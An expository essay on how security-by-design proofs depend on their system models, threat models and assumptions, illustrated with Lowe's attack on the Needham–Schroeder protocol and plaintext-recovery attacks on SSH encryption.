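# Security-by-design arguments and the models they rest on

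## The four steps and what their conclusion says

A security-by-design argument tries to show from a system's design, before anyone attacks it, that the system has some protective property. The property might be that an eavesdropper cannot learn a key, or that one program on a computer cannot read another's memory. Cryptographers, operating-system designers and chip makers all use such arguments, and aircraft manufacturers use similar ones about accidents. The usual alternative is to build the system, test it and fix whatever breaks, but tests cover only the attacks somebody thought of trying. The main attraction of a design argument is that it covers a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has tried.

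Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about its design (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*). This is a ground rule of the field. A defence that follows it has to rest on something other than the enemy's ignorance of the design, and its designers have to state what that is.

They state it in four steps. They describe how the system behaves (the system model) and what the attacker can do and wants (the threat model). They list what they take as true without proof (the assumptions). From all this they conclude that the system has a stated property. Bau and Mitchell (2011), in *Security Modeling and Analysis*, hold that the word "secure" has no meaning apart from such a description: until someone has fixed the system's behaviour, the attacker's powers and the property, the question whether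 the system is secure has no answer. Written out, the argument is a conditional:

> If the real system behaves as model M, every attacker lies in class T, and assumptions A hold, then property P holds.

Hall and colleagues also want designers to write down the functions they do not guarantee and the threats they do not protect against. Few designers do this thoroughly, because the list would describe ways to break their own product.

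### A password check, step by step

The designers of a website that checks passwords might want to claim that a thief who copies the password file still cannot learn a given user's password.

1. System model: the server never stores a password. It stores a hash, the output of a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. At login it hashes whatever the visitor typed and compares the result with the stored hash.
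2. Threat model: the thief has the file of hashes, knows the hash function and can afford 10^14 guesses. She wants one particular user's password.
3. Assumptions: the user picked twelve characters at random from the 62 letters and digits. The hash gives away nothing except whether a guess is right. The hardware, the operating system and the hashing library do what their documentation says.
4. Asserted property: the thief finds the password with a probability of at most about one in 32 million.

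The limit of 10^14 guesses comes from an example in Herley and van Oorschot, *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*; the other figures are invented. The proof is a single division. There are 62^12, or about 3.2 × 10^21, equally likely passwords, and each guess eliminates one, so the chance of guessing the password within the limit is 10^14 divided by 3.2 × 10^21, or about 3 × 10^-8.

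In formal verification, researchers prove that a mathematical model of a system meets a specification, a precise written statement of the required behaviour. Proofs about real systems run to thousands of lines, and researchers usually have a computer check them. The hardware, operating system and library in step 3 belong to the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the property to hold.

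Now suppose the thief installs a program that records the user's keystrokes. She gets the password within the day, whatever its length. The division is still correct, but her attack is outside the model. It breaks the real system without invalidating the proof about the model.

### Hazards in place of attackers

Safety engineers follow the same steps but need not assume an attacker. Instead of a threat model, they list hazards, which are conditions that can lead the system to do harm, and the failures that might cause them. They also estimate how likely and how severe each hazard is. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, describes safety as protecting a system's surroundings, above all people, from the system, and security as protecting the system from its surroundings.

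A system can therefore be unsafe while meeting its specification exactly. Suppose the password check locks an account after five wrong tries. The lock defends against someone guessing passwords at the login page, but on a hospital ward at night it may keep a tired doctor out of a patient's record, even though the software is doing exactly what its designers asked. Khlaaf gives the example of an automated car. An ordinary functional requirement is that the car should take the appropriate lane for its next turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

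The two fields also differ in what they can measure. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can observe, so engineers can use data to calculate how often a component will fail. Software faults are systematic, which means they have a definite cause and only a change to the design or its documentation removes them. An attacker makes systematic faults much worse because she can arrange the circumstances that trigger them. Herley and van Oorschot report the common remark that nature does not invent new kinds of storm when bridge-builders improve their bridges. They do not accept that security is therefore exempt from ordinary scientific standards, and point out that biologists and soldiers also deal with adversaries that adapt.

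### Validity and transfer

People often confuse two questions that the conditional raises. The first is whether P follows from M, T and A. The second is whether M, T and A describe the real system and the people who will attack it.

Logic alone settles whether P follows. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, define a proof as a sound deductive argument about a formal model, so its conclusion concerns the model and nothing else. No attack can refute it. An attack can refute the claim that the model fits, as the Rowhammer and Spectre attacks did for common assumptions about memory chips and processors. (A purported proof may of course contain a mistake, in which case it was never valid. Checking by machine guards against that.)

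The step from the model to the real system, here called transfer, is an empirical claim and needs empirical evidence. Herley and van Oorschot therefore insist that a rigorous deduction combined with a less than rigorous observation cannot yield a rigorous guarantee. They criticise the cryptographer Victor Shoup for writing that a security proof rules out all shortcuts, even unimagined ones, and leaves the attacker only a direct attack on the underlying mathematical problem. He is right within the model, but the keystroke recorder is a shortcut that the model doesn't include.

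Much of the confusion comes from the word "secure". Murray and van Oorschot distinguish between withstanding the attacks that actually occur over some period, withstanding all possible attacks, and withstanding every attack feasible for an adversary with specified powers. Proofs address the last of these, but buyers who read "proved secure" tend to think it means secure against all possible attacks, and marketing departments have little reason to correct them.

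Transfer is also easier to refute than to confirm. A break-in shows that something in M, T or A was false, but years without one do not show that everything was true, and no experiment can establish that attackers are unable to do something. Sometimes people do not collect the evidence they could. Since the late 1970s, system administrators have required capital letters, digits and special characters in passwords, on the assumption that the rule would push users towards random-looking strings. Herley and van Oorschot find few attempts to check that prediction in the following three decades. One reason was that the same source also recommended storing only hashes, which kept administrators from seeing what users chose. When researchers finally measured the rule's effect, they did not find the predicted one. In the example above, the one-in-32-million figure depends almost entirely on the assumption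 of random choice, which is also the assumption most likely to be false.

The asserted property can also differ from what users want. Bau and Mitchell mention email, whose designers originally set out to deliver every message to its address. A system could do this perfectly and still deliver large amounts of spam. Users later discovered that they wanted email to deliver only wanted messages.

### Three kinds of assumption

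Murray and van Oorschot sort the things a proof takes for granted largely by whether anyone on the defending side can make them true.

Environmental assumptions concern configuration and deployment, which the operator controls. For the password check, one such assumption is that no debugging log records what visitors type. The operator can check for such a log and switch it off.

Attack-model expectations concern the adversary's powers, which the defender cannot control. One example is the limit of 10^14 guesses. Murray and van Oorschot observe that these expectations create a moral hazard, because a researcher struggling with a proof can often finish it by assuming a weaker attacker. A justified limit has to come from outside the proof, for instance from the price of computing power, and it goes out of date as that price falls.

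Domain hypotheses are facts about the world that the designers take as given and cannot change. The usual one is that the hardware performs as its manual describes. If users choose their own passwords, the claim that passwords are random is also a domain hypothesis. If the site generates the passwords, the same claim becomes an environmental assumption, which the operator can inspect. Much good security engineering consists of turning domain hypotheses into environmental assumptions in this way.

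Judson and Feigenbaum (2022), in *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*, draw a distinction that cuts across these kinds. Some assumptions are separable, meaning their truth does not depend on any particular application. The standard examples are hardness assumptions in cryptography, which are unproved statements that no efficient algorithm solves a certain mathematical problem. Specialists can study such a statement once, and every system that relies on it benefits. Modelling assumptions, about how people behave or what an attacker can reach, need to be examined again for each application. For example, thousands of systems benefit from the same research on whether a good hash function resists reversal, but each site has to check whether its own users choose good passwords.

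The assumptions discussed so far may happen to be false, but in security an attacker can also make them false. As Schneider writes in *Putting Trust in Security Engineering*, "Assumptions are potential vulnerabilities." If a component behaves properly only while some condition holds, an attacker can succeed by making the condition fail. His plainest example is the buffer overflow. A programmer assumes that an incoming value will fit into the memory set aside for it, and the attacker sends a longer one, which overwrites whatever lies next to it. Judson and Feigenbaum give a subtler example. The security argument for Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard random-number generator, depended on the choice of certain numerical parameters. Researchers widely believe that the American National Security Agency chose them so as to leave itself a back door, which would mean that the argument did not apply to the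 generator even though its mathematics was correct.

People who mean the system no harm can do the same by accident. In *Assumption-Driven Design*, Loscocco, Gregory and Meushaw (2018) draw on decades of design reviews at the same agency to describe an enterprise with a closed, wired network. Its security depends on the assumption that only the enterprise's own machines can see its traffic, which is reasonable while the traffic stays in cables inside the building. Then the enterprise adds wireless access. The old argument is still valid, but it no longer describes the actual network. They recommend recording every assumption and reviewing the list whenever the design changes, though they concede that no mechanical procedure can determine when the list is complete.

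Designers can also replace one assumption with another, but they always have to trust something. Schneider gives the example of a service that needs protection from other programs. Running it as a separate process protects it, provided the operating system keeps processes apart. Putting that operating system inside a virtual machine reduces how much anyone must trust it, provided the hypervisor, the software layer that runs virtual machines, works correctly. The exchange is worthwhile because a hypervisor can be smaller than an operating system and so easier to understand.

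### How good the model has to be

A model does not have to be accurate and complete for its proofs to be useful. If it did, the whole method would fail, because no model of a real computer is either. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) require only that a model be adequate, meaning that it predicts the relevant features at the precision the question needs. Newton's mechanics is false but adequate for many purposes, though not for the orbit of an electron. What counts as adequate depends on the property being proved.

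Consider first properties of the form "no run does X", where a run is one complete sequence of actions by the system and its attacker. The argument for transfer is short:

- Every run of the real system is also a run of the model.
- No run of the model does X.
- Therefore no run of the real system does X.

The model can be very inaccurate, as long as it errs by including too much. Such a model is called conservative, or an over-approximation. The thief with 10^14 guesses is a conservative model of a thief who can make only a billion. Bau and Mitchell point out more generally that a system that keeps a property against a stronger threat model also keeps it against a weaker one.

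A conservative model may contain a run that does X but could never happen in reality, and then the proof fails for a system that was fine. Designers may also add defences against attacks nobody can mount. Murray and van Oorschot call this situation "defensively conservative, but safe" and note that it leaves users with a slower system or fewer functions. A server that turns everybody away satisfies every property of the form "no run lets a stranger in", so showing that the right password opens the account requires a separate argument.

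A model that leaves out behaviour, by contrast, undermines the argument. If the website has a forgotten-password page that lets in anyone who knows the user's mother's maiden name, and the system model omits that page, then runs that pass through it are runs of the real system but not of the model. The first line of the argument is then false, and the proof does not apply to those runs. More precision elsewhere in the model would not help. The physicists who designed the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 were able, knew the stakes and understood the underlying theory, but they made a similar error. They predicted a yield of four to eight megatons and got fifteen because, as Ord and colleagues relate, their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

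Whether an omission matters depends on the property being proved. Murray and van Oorschot examine a proof by Khakpour and colleagues that programs on a certain ARM processor cannot read one another's data. In the processor's manual, the results of some instructions are "UNKNOWN" and can change from moment to moment. The formal model represents the unknown value as one fixed constant, so it omits some of the chip's possible behaviours. One could therefore prove in the model that a given instruction always returns the same unknown value, which would be false of real processors. The discrepancy is probably harmless for the isolation property because, under the manual's rules, unknown values must not reveal anything a program could not otherwise read. Murray and van Oorschot suggest that letting the value vary freely might have been more accurate.

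Letting a value vary freely is always safe for "no run does X". For secrecy it is not, and this surprises most people who meet it for the first time. Here is a loose specification and a program that meets it:

- Specification: print 0 or print 1.
- Program: print the secret bit.

The program does only what the specification permits, yet it reveals the secret when the specification does not. Under the specification, either output can occur with either secret, so an observer who sees a 1 learns nothing about the secret. The program never produces two of the four combinations (secret 0 with output 1, and secret 1 with output 0), so its output reveals the secret. Secrecy depends on the whole set of possible runs, because for anything the observer sees, there must be another run with a different secret that looks the same. If a designer removes runs, those matching runs may be lost. Computer scientists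 call this the refinement paradox, where refinement means replacing a loose description with a more definite one.

This happens on ordinary websites. A specification might allow the server to answer a failed login with either "unknown user" or "wrong password". A programmer who wants to be helpful shows whichever is true, which lets a stranger find out who has an account. To prevent this, developers can prove secrecy for the finished program or write a specification that leaves the programmer no choice about anything an attacker can observe. Requiring a fair coin toss whatever the secret, instead of allowing either value, would also have ruled out the program that prints the secret bit.

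### What a very small proved probability is worth

Some arguments end in a number. If a proof puts the chance of failure at one in a billion, how much of that figure should anyone believe about the real system? Ord and colleagues, who were writing about catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and accidents at particle accelerators, answer with a formula from elementary probability:

> P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

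X is the bad event. A, which earlier stood for the list of assumptions, here means that the argument is sound, with an adequate theory and model and correct calculations. A safety report or a security proof gives P(X | A), the chance of the event if the argument is sound, but a decision-maker wants P(X), the chance of the event whether or not the argument is sound.

In an invented example, the proved chance of failure is one in a billion, the models have a 1% chance of being wrong, and the system has a 10% chance of failing if they are.

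> P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The result is one in a thousand, a million times the proved figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Improving the proved figure to one in a trillion would barely change the result, while halving the chance that the models are wrong would halve it. If the proved figure were 10%, the correction would make little difference, so the formula matters most for arguments that claim very low probabilities.

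A 1% chance of error is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and serious flaws do not always lead to retraction. They also examine the safety case for an American particle collider, which used an argument of about thirty steps to conclude that the yearly risk of one exotic disaster was at most two in a billion. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being unsound. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument five years after the collider had started. When they repaired it, the estimated risk was lower, so an unsound argument for safety can still have a true conclusion.

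P(X | not A) measures that possibility. If a safety engineer's model omits some rare combination of faults, that combination may never occur during the machine's life, but attackers will be looking for any way in that a security model omits. P(X | not A) should therefore be higher for the same modelling error in security than in safety, and higher still when the system protects something valuable.

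Ord and colleagues divide an argument's soundness into the adequacy of its theory, the adequacy of its model and the correctness of its calculations. Machine-checked proof deals almost entirely with the calculations. It can bring the chance of a calculation error close to zero without changing the chance that the model is inadequate. Adding a second argument that shares no premises with the first reduces the risk further. If each has a 1% chance of being unsound and the two are independent, the chance that both are unsound is one in ten thousand, and the one-in-a-thousand figure above drops to about one in a hundred thousand. But independence is itself an assumption, and often a poor one. Schneider warns that layered defences help only to the extent that they do not share vulnerabilities. By the same reasoning, two proofs that both rely on the processor's manual count for little more than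 one if the manual is wrong.

An obvious objection is that nobody knows these probabilities. Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values are highly unlikely to be available. Murray and van Oorschot consider attaching likelihoods to a proof's assumptions and call quantification without large amounts of data "necessarily fraught". Herley and van Oorschot cite a survey that found little evidence that numbers can represent security correctly. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues, about public risks in general, that rough expert estimates are all there is when a choice cannot wait and doing nothing is one of the options. That is true, but it does not make the estimates any better, and a figure like the 10% above deserves very little trust.

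Despite the objection, the formula is useful for checking a claimed risk. P(X) can never be smaller than P(X | not A) P(not A), so anyone who claims that the real system's risk is one in a billion must also accept that this product is no larger than one in a billion. If wrong models would lead to failure one time in ten, the chance that the models are wrong can be at most one in a hundred million. Hardly anyone could have evidence for that, which is clear without any measurement.

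## The Needham–Schroeder protocol: a dishonest participant left out

An authentication protocol is a fixed exchange of messages that lets two computers on a network verify each other's identity. Needham and Schroeder published some of the earliest in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (1978). One of them needs only three messages once the parties have each other's keys. Gavin Lowe, at Oxford, broke it seventeen years later. By then, researchers had analysed it in a formal logic and derived the result its designers wanted.

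### The three messages

The protocol uses public-key encryption. Every participant has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a matching secret key, which only its owner holds and which is needed to decrypt that message. The full protocol has seven messages, but four of them only fetch public keys from a trusted server. The remaining three do the authentication. With participants called Alice and Bob, they are:

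> 1. Alice → Bob: {Na, A}Kb
> 2. Bob → Alice: {Na, Nb}Ka
> 3. Alice → Bob: {Nb}Kb

A is Alice's name, and Ka and Kb are Alice's and Bob's public keys. Braces followed by a key mean the sender has encrypted the contents with that key. Na and Nb are nonces, random numbers that Alice and Bob respectively generate for this exchange only.

Only Bob can read message 1, so when Na comes back in message 2, Alice concludes that Bob sent it. Only Alice can read message 2, so when Nb comes back in message 3, Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice. They can then put the nonces into later messages as proof of the sender's identity.

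Needham and Schroeder did not claim to have proved any of this. They warned that such protocols are "prone to extremely subtle errors" that normal operation is unlikely to reveal, and they asked for techniques to verify the protocols.

### The 1989 analysis

Needham co-wrote *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989), which introduced what is now called BAN logic, a set of rules for working out what each participant is entitled to believe after each message. The paper's analysis of the public-key protocol has the usual four steps.

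1. System model: Alice, Bob and the server carry out one run of the protocol. An "idealised" version of each message spells out what its sender means. The real message 2 is a pair of numbers. The idealised one is the statement "Nb is a secret shared by Alice and Bob", with Na attached to prove where it came from.
2. Threat model: there may be hostile intruders, but the participants are honest. The analysis makes "no attempt to deal with the authentication of an untrustworthy principal", a principal being a participant.
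3. Assumptions: the encryption works. Each participant trusts the server about public keys, and believes that the nonce he or she invented is new and is a secret between the two of them.
4. Asserted property: at the end, Alice believes that Bob believes Nb is their shared secret, and Bob believes that Alice believes the same of Na.

Alice uses two rules to get from message 2 to her conclusion. The first lets her believe that Bob once made a statement if she receives it with Na attached and believes that Na is a secret between her and Bob. The second lets her believe that Bob still holds the statement to be true if she also believes it is recent. She has just invented Na, so anything attached to it must be recent. Bob reasons the same way about message 3.

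The derivation was useful because Burrows and colleagues could complete it only by assuming that the server's messages containing public keys were fresh, although nothing in those messages shows it. An intruder could therefore replay an old message and get Alice to use a key whose secret half someone had since stolen. Burrows and colleagues called the assumption surprising and suggested adding timestamps. They also stated that they assumed honest participants, but they presented this as a limit on the scope of the work and did not call it surprising or suggest a fix.

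### Lowe's attack

*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) added a third participant, here called Ivan. Ivan is a legitimate network user with his own public key, Ki. He can also intercept messages and send messages under other people's names. The attack begins when Alice opens an ordinary session with him.

| Step | Session | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice with Ivan | Alice → Ivan: {Na, A}Ki |
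| 2 | False session with Bob | Ivan, posing as Alice → Bob: {Na, A}Kb |
| 3 | False session with Bob | Bob → Alice, intercepted by Ivan: {Na, Nb}Ka |
| 4 | Alice with Ivan | Ivan → Alice: {Na, Nb}Ka |
| 5 | Alice with Ivan | Alice → Ivan: {Nb}Ki |
| 6 | False session with Bob | Ivan, posing as Alice → Bob: {Nb}Kb |

Ivan decrypts Alice's first message, learns Na and encrypts the message again for Bob. Bob replies as the protocol requires. Ivan cannot read the reply, because it is encrypted for Alice, so he passes it to her unchanged. Alice finds her own nonce next to a new one, as she expects in a reply from Ivan, and sends the new nonce back to him. He now has both nonces and can finish the session with Bob.

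Alice and Bob have followed the protocol exactly and nobody has broken any encryption, yet Bob wrongly believes he has a session with Alice. Lowe points out that if Bob is a bank, Ivan can now send him both nonces with an instruction to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to Ivan's.

### What the derivation had taken for granted

Every inference in the 1989 derivation was valid. Bob's reasoning starts from the assumption that Nb is a secret between him and Alice, but at step 5 Alice unknowingly reveals it. From then on, the premise of the rule about attached secrets is false, so Bob cannot use the rule to infer who sent the last message.

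The idealised messages fail as well. The idealised message 2 names Alice and Bob, while the real message names nobody. Burrows and colleagues justified such additions on the ground that nobody would send the message without believing them. This is right among honest participants. If Alice has sent Na to one honest person, only that person can send it back, so the message doesn't need to name its sender. Once a dishonest participant like Ivan is allowed in, the message has to include the name. The system model was adequate only under a threat model that was too weak.

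An outsider could not have carried out this attack. Suppose the attacker controls the whole network, but Alice opens sessions only with honest people. He never learns her nonces, because she encrypts them only for those people. If he invents a nonce and sends it to Bob in her name, only Alice can read Bob's reply, and she ignores it because she does not recognise the nonce. Canetti, Meadows and Syverson note in *Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols* that the attack works only if one of the principals first tries to communicate with somebody untrustworthy.

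In a second paper, Lowe called the 1989 derivation an "incorrect proof". Canetti and colleagues instead attribute the attack to a change in assumptions about the attacker. Their description is better, because the 1989 paper states on its second page that it excludes dishonest participants. Still, that statement would not have protected a bank that had adopted the protocol for a network open to the public.

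The 1978 paper is less clear about insiders. Needham and Schroeder assumed an intruder who could place a computer in every communication path and alter, copy, replay or forge messages, which they called an extreme view but the only safe one. They also assumed that each participant had a secure computer, and said they were providing a service to "principals that choose to communicate securely". They did not say outright that those principals were honest with one another. In their section on digital signatures, they did plan for one kind of dishonest participant, a sender who later denies having sent a message.

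Later accounts are more definite. Needham's *Keynote Address* (1999) recalls that he and Schroeder were quite explicit about the environment and assumed that the principals "worked in the way they were supposed to work". In *Protocol Analysis, Composability and Computation*, Anderson and Bond write that the inventors claimed only to protect honest insiders from dishonest outsiders, but this refers to the other protocol in Needham and Schroeder's paper, which uses shared keys. These are recollections and readings from two decades later. The original text is consistent with them, though less explicit than Needham remembered.

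### One more field

Lowe's repair puts Bob's name into the second message:

> 2. Bob → Alice: {B, Na, Nb}Ka

Ivan can still intercept this message and forward it to Alice. But she opened her session with Ivan, so she expects his name in the message, and she stops when she sees Bob's. Ivan cannot change the name, because he cannot decrypt the message, and he cannot write a new message with his own name in it, because he does not know Nb.

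The repair follows a rule Abadi and Needham had published the year before, that a message should name any participant whose identity matters to its meaning. The idealised message 2 of 1989 already contained both names. A programmer who had encoded that version word for word would have produced a protocol that resists Lowe's attack.

Banks lost money learning the same rule. Anderson and Bond describe cash cards that stored the customer's encrypted PIN on the magnetic strip, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal realized he could make a card with his own encrypted PIN and somebody else's account number. He stole a lot of money this way and then wrote a manual in prison.

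### From a small system to any system

Lowe at first only conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe, and he was right to be careful, since the original had looked safe too. He provided evidence in his second paper, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*. FDR is a model checker, a program that searches through all the possible behaviours of a small modelled system. It takes a description of the system and a specification, and tests whether the specification allows every sequence of events the system can produce.

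Lowe modelled Alice, Bob and the most general intruder he could. The intruder can intercept any message, decrypt what is encrypted with his own key, replay what he cannot read and build new messages from any nonces he has learned. The model does not prescribe a strategy for him. One specification required that Alice commit to a session with Bob only if Bob had taken part, and the original protocol met it. The other required the same with the roles reversed, and the model checker FDR found that the original protocol violated it. FDR printed the sequence of events in the attack described above. It found no attack on the repaired protocol.

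That result covered one initiator and one responder, each with a single nonce and so a single run. A real network has many users, who run many sessions at once and act in both roles. Lowe closed the gap by hand, with a proof that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one. For the case where Ivan poses as Alice, it goes roughly like this:

- To finish a session with Bob, Ivan must return Nb, which Bob has sent only inside {B, Na, Nb}Ka.
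- Ivan cannot decrypt that message, so he has to get Alice to do it, by delivering it to her as message 2 of a session she has opened.
- Alice accepts it only if she opened that session with Bob.

So only two sessions matter, however many others are running, and the search of the small system would have covered them. In this case the proof does not need the search, because Alice did open a session with Bob and he is not mistaken about her. A separate step shows that several cooperating intruders can do no more than one could alone.

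Lowe explicitly assumed that attackers cannot guess keys, that secret keys stay secret, that nobody can alter an encrypted message without being able to decrypt it, and that a recipient can always tell an encrypted message 1 from an encrypted message 2. The third assumption can fail in practice. Under cipher block chaining, a common way of encrypting long messages block by block, an attacker can sometimes cut an encrypted message into pieces that are themselves validly encrypted. Lowe says his proof does not hold in that case.

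### The Dolev–Yao attacker

*On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) described Lowe's type of intruder six years before the BAN analysis. Dolev and Yao's attacker can obtain any message that passes through the network. The 1978 intruder already had full access to the network, but this attacker is also a legitimate user, who can start a conversation with anyone and with whom anyone can start one.

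In one of Dolev and Yao's examples, Alice sends Bob a secret text M as {M}Kb, and Bob acknowledges it by returning {M}Ka. Ivan intercepts the first message and sends it to Bob under his own name. Bob follows the protocol and returns {M}Ki, which Ivan can read. Dolev and Yao prove that the protocol is secure if each sender's name goes inside the encryption along with M. But if the designer then encrypts M once more before adding the name, which looks like extra caution, Ivan can break the protocol again.

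Burrows and colleagues knew Dolev and Yao's work and cited it for matters they were leaving out. It would not have settled their question anyway, because Dolev and Yao asked whether an attacker could learn a secret text, and their methods covered only two restricted families of protocols. Their model of the attacker stayed in use longer than their methods. In the version that Canetti and colleagues describe as standard, honest participants cannot tell which other participants are corrupt, and attackers may obtain the keys of past sessions.

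The model is conservative about who can send what to whom, since few real attackers control a whole network, but it underestimates their ability to break codes. Dolev and Yao assume perfect encryption, in which a message reveals nothing without the key, and a directory of public keys that nobody can tamper with. Real encryption can reveal the length of a message, or let someone change it without reading it. The model leaves out attacks that exploit these weaknesses. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008), in *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, later proved the repaired protocol secure with actual cryptographic algorithms. They describe the earlier proofs as resting on "unfounded abstractions from cryptography".

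Canetti and colleagues also deny that the standard attacker model is definitive. One of their examples is an early version of SSL, a protocol for securing connections between a client and a server, which allowed weak encryption for export and strong encryption for domestic use. An attacker could break a weak key while the session was still live, then open a new session with the server in the client's name, using strong encryption and the same key. When the server asked for the client's signature on a challenge, the attacker could pass the challenge to the real client, which would treat it as part of a routine reconnection and sign it.

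## SSH encryption: proofs about a simpler protocol than the one in use

System administrators use the SSH (Secure Shell) protocol to log in to remote computers and manage them. *Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023) reports over 15 million SSH servers on the open internet. A connection opens with a handshake, in which client and server agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity. After that, both sides encrypt everything they send.

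Cryptographers published security proofs for SSH's encryption in 2002, 2010 and 2016, and they and others published attacks on it in 2009, 2016 and 2023. The proofs assumed a strong enough attacker, unlike the 1989 analysis of Needham and Schroeder's protocol. Where an attack succeeded despite a proof, it was because the system model described a simpler protocol than the one programmers had built.

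### The packet

An SSH packet has four parts:

- the packet length (4 bytes), which gives the number of bytes in the other three parts
- the padding length (1 byte)
- the payload, which is the message itself
- the padding, between 4 and 255 random bytes that fill up the last block.

In the original design, the sender encrypts all four parts and appends a message authentication code (MAC), a short check value that only someone with the secret key can compute. The MAC covers the unencrypted packet and a sequence number, which starts at 0 when the connection opens and goes up by one with each packet. Each side keeps its own count, so the sender doesn't transmit the sequence number. If an attacker deletes, repeats or reorders packets, the two counts no longer agree and the MAC check fails. The designers encrypted the length so that an eavesdropper could not see where one packet ends and the next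 begins.

Most early SSH connections used cipher block chaining (CBC). The cipher works on blocks of fixed size, usually 16 bytes, and the sender combines each plaintext block p with the ciphertext block before it, then encrypts the result with the cipher F:

> c_i = F(c_(i-1) ⊕ p_i)
>
> p_i = c_(i-1) ⊕ F^-1(c_i)

The sign ⊕ means comparing two blocks bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The second line shows how the receiver decrypts. The first block of a packet has no predecessor in that packet, so it needs a starting value. SSH used the last ciphertext block of the previous packet.

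### The 2002 proof

This choice of starting value was a flaw, because an attacker who knows the value in advance and can influence what the sender encrypts can work out which of two messages a packet contains. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002), in *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, proposed small changes and proved four variants of the protocol secure. SSH-$NPC keeps CBC but sends a fresh random starting value with each packet. SSH-CTR uses counter mode, in which the cipher turns a running counter into a keystream of random-looking bits that the sender combines with the message. The other two, SSH-CTRIV-CBC and SSH-EIV-CBC, keep CBC and compute the starting value by encryption, so the attacker never sees it.

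1. System model: the receiver takes one complete ciphertext, decrypts it, decodes it and checks the MAC. It returns either the message or an error. All failures produce the same error, and after the first one the receiver returns nothing else. The packet length field does not appear.
2. Threat model: the attacker submits pairs of messages, and the sender encrypts either the left message of every pair or the right message of every pair. The attacker may also give the receiver any ciphertexts he likes. He wants to find out whether he is seeing left or right.
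3. Assumptions: the cipher and the MAC algorithm meet the standard definitions of strength.
4. Asserted property: no attacker with feasible resources does noticeably better than guessing, and none can get the receiver to accept a packet that the sender did not send at that place in the sequence.

The left-or-right game is a demanding test, even though it looks artificial. An attacker who could learn even one bit of a message could win by submitting pairs that differ in that bit.

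Three years later, in a draft standard, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2005) described the result as a fact about software. They wrote that an SSH application that adopted their modifications "will provably resist" a list of attacks, at least in its encryption and authentication code. But the theorem was about an algorithm that receives whole ciphertexts, which no SSH application does.

### Reading the length before checking the packet

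A real receiver gets a stream of bytes, in pieces of whatever size the network delivers. It has to decrypt the first block to read the length, since otherwise it does not know how many bytes to wait for, and it can't check the MAC until they have all arrived. In 2009 Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, turned this into a way of reading encrypted text:

1. The attacker records a ciphertext block c whose plaintext p he wants, along with the ciphertext block b that came before it.
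2. He waits until the connection is quiet and sends c to the server, which treats it as the first block of a new packet.
3. The server decrypts c, combines the result with the last ciphertext block it received, d, and reads the first 32 bits as a packet length.
4. The attacker sends random data, one block at a time. When the server has as many bytes as the length calls for, it checks the MAC, finds it wrong and disconnects. The amount of data he has sent gives him the length.

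Now let q be the block that the server computed in step 3.

> q = d ⊕ F^-1(c)
>
> p = b ⊕ F^-1(c)
>
> therefore p = b ⊕ d ⊕ q

The attacker saw b and d on the network and has just learned the first 32 bits of q, so he can calculate the first 32 bits of p. The attack would succeed every time against a server that did only this, though he would have to send about 2^27 blocks on average, or roughly two gigabytes.

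OpenSSH, by far the most widely used implementation at the time, ran two checks on the length first. It rejected any length below 5 or above 2^18 bytes, mainly to stop attackers from tying up the server with absurd values. Then it rejected any length that did not work out to a whole number of blocks. Both checks made the attack less likely to work, but they also gave the attacker something to observe.

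A length of at most 2^18 has zeros in the first 14 of its 32 bits, except for 2^18 itself, so a random block passes the first check with a probability of about 2^-14 (one in 16,384). The attacker can tell when a block has passed, because OpenSSH sent an error message when the first check failed but closed the connection silently when the second failed. He then knows 14 bits of the plaintext. A random block passes both checks with a probability of about 2^-18 (one in 262,144). The server then waits for more data, and the attacker recovers all 32 bits by counting at most 2^14 blocks.

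Each attempt ends the connection, but some clients reconnect automatically and send the same password again. An attacker who carefully chooses when to inject the block can then get 32 bits of the password within 2^14 + 2^4 (16,400) connections.

Albrecht and colleagues tested the attack on OpenSSH 4.7 over a virtual network. On a server altered so that a block passed the first check about one time in four, they reliably recovered 32 bits. On the unaltered server they recovered 14 bits several times but never 32 in the time they had. The 2^-18 probability of recovering 32 bits is therefore a calculation, supported by tests of the steps that follow the length checks.

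### What the attack did to the proof

The CBC mode that OpenSSH used had no security proof, since Bellare and colleagues had already shown it to be flawed. The attack matters for the theory because it also works against SSH-$NPC, one of the four variants they had proved secure, if a programmer implements that variant in OpenSSH in the obvious way.

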